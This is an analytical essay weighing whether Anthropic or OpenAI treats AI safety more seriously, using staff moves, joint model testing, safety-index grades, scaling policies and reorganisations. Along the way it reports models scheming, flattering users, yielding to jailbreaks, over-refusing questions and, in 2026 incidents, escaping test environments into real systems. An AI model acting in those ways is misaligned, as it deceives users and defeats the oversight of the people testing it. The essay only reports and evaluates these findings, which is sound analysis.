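Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and at the initial price the average stake of its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore. A few very large early holdings raise that average, and an estimated 598 employees other than the founders had more than $100 million each.

Nobody who moved in 2024 could have known this. The researchers did know that Anthropic was smaller and had more room to grow, but anyone who cared only about money also had good reasons to stay at OpenAI. Its value was rising too, and Nolan cites reports that some of its top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI also reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop people joining Sutskever's startup.

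There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff care about more than pay either way. Fortune (2025) reported that when Meta was offering packages of $100 million in 2025, Amodei said plenty of his staff had turned such offers down and some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He has an interest in saying so. Refusing could also make financial sense for someone with a large stake in Anthropic, which was then worth $61.5 billion and would be worth more than $1 trillion at the end of 2026.

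Amodei now seems less sure of his recruits' motives. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about new people coming for the money and not the mission (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*). In August 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that interviewers had started to ask about this directly. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) explains that they ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy.

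An obvious objection to Amodei's complaint is that Anthropic caused the problem. The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that it reportedly pays more than any other AI company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*. The interview question is also a weak test because, as with a friendly farewell, people can easily say the right thing without meaning it. Fore reports that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on coaching, and a coached applicant will know what to say. However, the worry is about people joining a company on the verge of a huge share sale, so it is much weaker evidence about the motives of an alignment researcher who joined in 2024.

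The share sale will provide a better test. If equity kept people at Anthropic, more of them should leave once they can sell. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised that possibility on the first day of trading, but two weeks later it is still too early to tell. Cat Wu, who ran the product side of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had already left for OpenAI two weeks before the sale. She was one of three senior people to leave Claude Code in a fortnight, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

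### Moves after 2024

Of the later moves, Andrea Vallone's best fits the safety explanation. She spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependence or mental distress. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. But Leike was already doing alignment research there, so her move also fits the colleagues explanation.

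Andrej Karpathy's arrival in May 2026 fits the safety explanation badly. He was a founding member of OpenAI and later ran the computer vision team behind Tesla's Autopilot. At Anthropic he joined the pre-training team, which runs the first and largest stage of a model's training, to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He wrote that he was excited to "get back to R&D" and that the next few years at the frontier would be especially formative, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*. He seems to have wanted to do research at a leading company, so his move, like Kingma's, is not much evidence that OpenAI founders joined Anthropic over safety.

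Researchers in this market follow their colleagues. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and Nolan reports that two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed shortly afterwards. These count as three moves to Anthropic, but the second and third may have depended on the first. Murati had a similar effect. She recruited 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her startup, and Schulman left Anthropic to join her despite Anthropic's supposed appeal on safety.

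Other people haven't moved consistently from less safe companies to safer ones. Lilian Weng, formerly OpenAI's head of safety, helped Murati found Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving because the strain of running a startup had affected her health and she wanted a narrower role. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build better ones. It is also hard to see each of Luke Metz's moves as a new judgment of his employers. He left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, went back to OpenAI in 2026 and then left for Meta within the year, Axios reported.

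Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction from Leike. He left his AI safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for preparing the company for severe risks from its models. Altman called him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and wrote that there was not much time for the work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. His move would be surprising if safety researchers simply avoided the company they trusted less, since he had seen Anthropic from the inside. He may have thought that OpenAI was serious about safety, or that it needed help.

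Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI is ambiguous in the same way. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, later appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reports that he also joined the company's board, but the Foundation's more exact announcement describes him as a non-voting observer there. He said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that the committee's job was harder and more important than ever. He could accept the seat without approving of OpenAI's record, because his role is to supervise the company.

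The safety explanation is therefore hard to test. A researcher who thinks OpenAI is the more careless company has a reason to leave it for Anthropic, as Leike did, but also a reason to join OpenAI and try to make it safer. Even when a researcher moves purely out of concern for safety, the move doesn't show which company they think is more careless unless they explain their choice.

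## Do the two companies treat safety differently in practice?

Outside graders rate Anthropic above OpenAI on safety, mainly for its governance and for how much it publishes. Neither company has consistently done better in tests of the models themselves, and both have loosened the rules they wrote for dangerous models. This evidence is independent of what Leike, Schulman and Kingma thought of their employers.

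### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

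OpenAI (2025) reported results in four areas:

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model sticks to its built-in instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a model resists prompts designed to defeat its safety training | o3 and o4-mini generally beat Claude |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
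| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or secretly works against them | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse |

Claude's narrow win in the first row may be partly due to how OpenAI built the test. Its testers had found prompts that worked against particular OpenAI models and reused them on Claude. Prompts that work against one model will often fail against another. The hallucination result doesn't clearly favour either company. For someone checking a drug dose, a refusal is better than a wrong answer, but a model that refuses most questions isn't much use. OpenAI also found that Claude's accuracy was still low on the questions it did answer.

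When the two companies tested each other's models, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse on simulated misuse, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also lists o4-mini among the models that were too willing to help. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that every model except o3 had some problem with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong.

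OpenAI's o3 was the best-behaved model in Anthropic's tests, and that finding deserves some trust because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise it. But OpenAI had also made the models that caused the most concern about misuse, so a model's maker was a poor guide to how it would behave.

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better than the other's. Both companies have since replaced these models several times. Neither this exercise nor the GPT-5.2 audit that Leike cited could test his complaint about how OpenAI was preparing for much more capable systems.

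### Grades from outside experts

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that OpenAI and Anthropic answered. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI came second with a C (2.28), down from a C+ the previous winter.

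| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- |

Anthropic's biggest lead is in governance, followed by current harms and information sharing. The two companies got the same letter grade in existential safety, which covers efforts to keep control of systems that could threaten humanity's survival. This is the category closest to Leike's complaint, and reviewers called the whole industry's efforts in it "entirely inadequate". OpenAI scored slightly higher in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a more varied group of outside testers.

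The reviewers also found that OpenAI's leaders sounded more reassuring in public than the company's commercial conduct and position on legislation justified. They did not criticise Anthropic for this, but they did criticise its "questionable military engagements".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. These views probably lower every company's grades more than they change the ranking, but they could still help Anthropic if reviewers favour a company that describes the dangers as they do. Mistral, a French company that came last, complained that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers needed to run and modify a model. That objection matters little to this comparison because OpenAI and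 Anthropic both keep the weights of their leading models private.

The dependence on documents is a bigger problem. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, and reviewers can give little credit in the other categories for good work that a company doesn't disclose. A company that writes thorough policies and ignores them could score well until somebody noticed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

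The 0.38-point gap is also hard to interpret. The seven reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute published only the averages. If the reviewers disagreed widely, a slightly different panel might have scored the companies equally. Anthropic also came first in the previous edition, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation. However, the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's latest reorganisation and before the worst of that summer's incidents came to light.

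### The rules for dangerous models

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both are voluntary, and both companies have weakened theirs.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

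Anthropic replaced that approach with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026 and revised the text four more times by July (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

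The two companies differ most visibly in their rules for AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, measured by the compute and better methods behind them, they would have to improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

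Once a developer reaches that point, Anthropic thinks it should have to make a strong case that even a team backed by a powerful state could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and public risk reports that at least one outside expert will review. These promises are useful, but Anthropic could keep them all and still continue training a model that failed the test it recommends for the industry.

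Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", and it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A commenter on the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that if the commitment had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have written that down at the start. Any competitor can also use the argument, so it is a poor way to tell a careful company from a careless one. The index's reviewers want Anthropic to restore the pause commitment.

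OpenAI had made a similar move ten months earlier. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to say so publicly if it did. The exception was narrower than Anthropic's later change, because a rival had to act first. But OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks tracked under the framework and dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of quietly cutting its commitments.

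Under OpenAI's system, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges what safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can overrule it. The index's reviewers asked OpenAI to remove that power. They also asked both companies for measurable thresholds, since a company that interprets its own vague threshold can easily decide that it doesn't apply.

Neither framework determines how much a company spends on safety. Neither company appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety research, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's 20% pledge or find out whether Leike's team gets more at Anthropic. That figure would be more useful than most of the 37 indicators for testing what Leike said in 2024.

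### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up or moved its safety teams since it dissolved its Superalignment team. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, who advised the company on that subject, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish.

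Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the role in less than a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to reasoning research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. It later hired Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness.

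In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

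There is a reasonable case for such a merger, because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it early, when it is easier to change. But one executive now has to weigh research progress against safety, and staff who disagree with her decision have no separate safety chief to take their side. Which effect is stronger depends on whether safety staff can still delay a release, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

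The turnover is still a bad sign. Safety work often takes years, and people are less likely to challenge a launch if they expect their team to be moved. But the number of teams OpenAI has closed overstates the loss, because some of their members carried on similar work elsewhere in the company.

### What insiders have said since

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in October 2026, and David Robinson resigned from the company. These events had different causes, so they shouldn't be treated as a single protest. A dismissal is the employer's decision and doesn't by itself show what the researcher thought of the company's safety work.

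Jacob Coxon is a better witness for this comparison because he worked at both companies. On 8 September 2026, he announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research at the two. He wrote that both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately replied to her questions, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

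Coxon's charge is about the companies' motives and is hard to check. He also didn't say which company was worse. But he was giving up a job at the supposedly safer one, and if he had found it very different from OpenAI, he would probably have said so. His account is modest evidence against a large gap between the two.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he felt more comfortable working at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He did not name the competitors. He also thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, since a leading AI company can do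 some useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how it tests for danger.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the only viable excuse for trying was that somebody else would do it anyway. He thought Anthropic should perhaps "unilaterally drop out of the race" at some point, and wished he were more confident that it would if that time came. Less than four months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

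A reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking Anthropic shares when his work could bear on whether a model was safe to release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said he would accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and might give them up later. This candour makes him more believable, but he was judging both Anthropic and its competitors as an outsider when he wrote the essay. Coxon had seen two of these companies from the inside and condemned both. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic's staff may worry more about the dangers than OpenAI's do, and competition may still push the companies into similar decisions.

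### Incidents in 2026

Both companies disclosed harmful or unauthorised actions by their models in 2026. In the most serious cases, announced about a week apart that summer, models broke out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both companies had failed at the basic task of containing models during tests, and both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

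It would be tempting to count each company's disclosures and call the one with fewer the safer. The trouble is that the public count depends on three things:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share the company notices × share it publishes

Suppose one company has 20 incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes all those it notices, so it discloses 16. Another has 40, notices 30% and publishes half of those, so it discloses 6. The second company had twice as many incidents but looks much safer, because it watched its models less closely and told the public less. Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers. Even the true counts would need adjusting for how much each company uses and tests its models, since a company that runs ten times as many agents will have more accidents at the same level of care.
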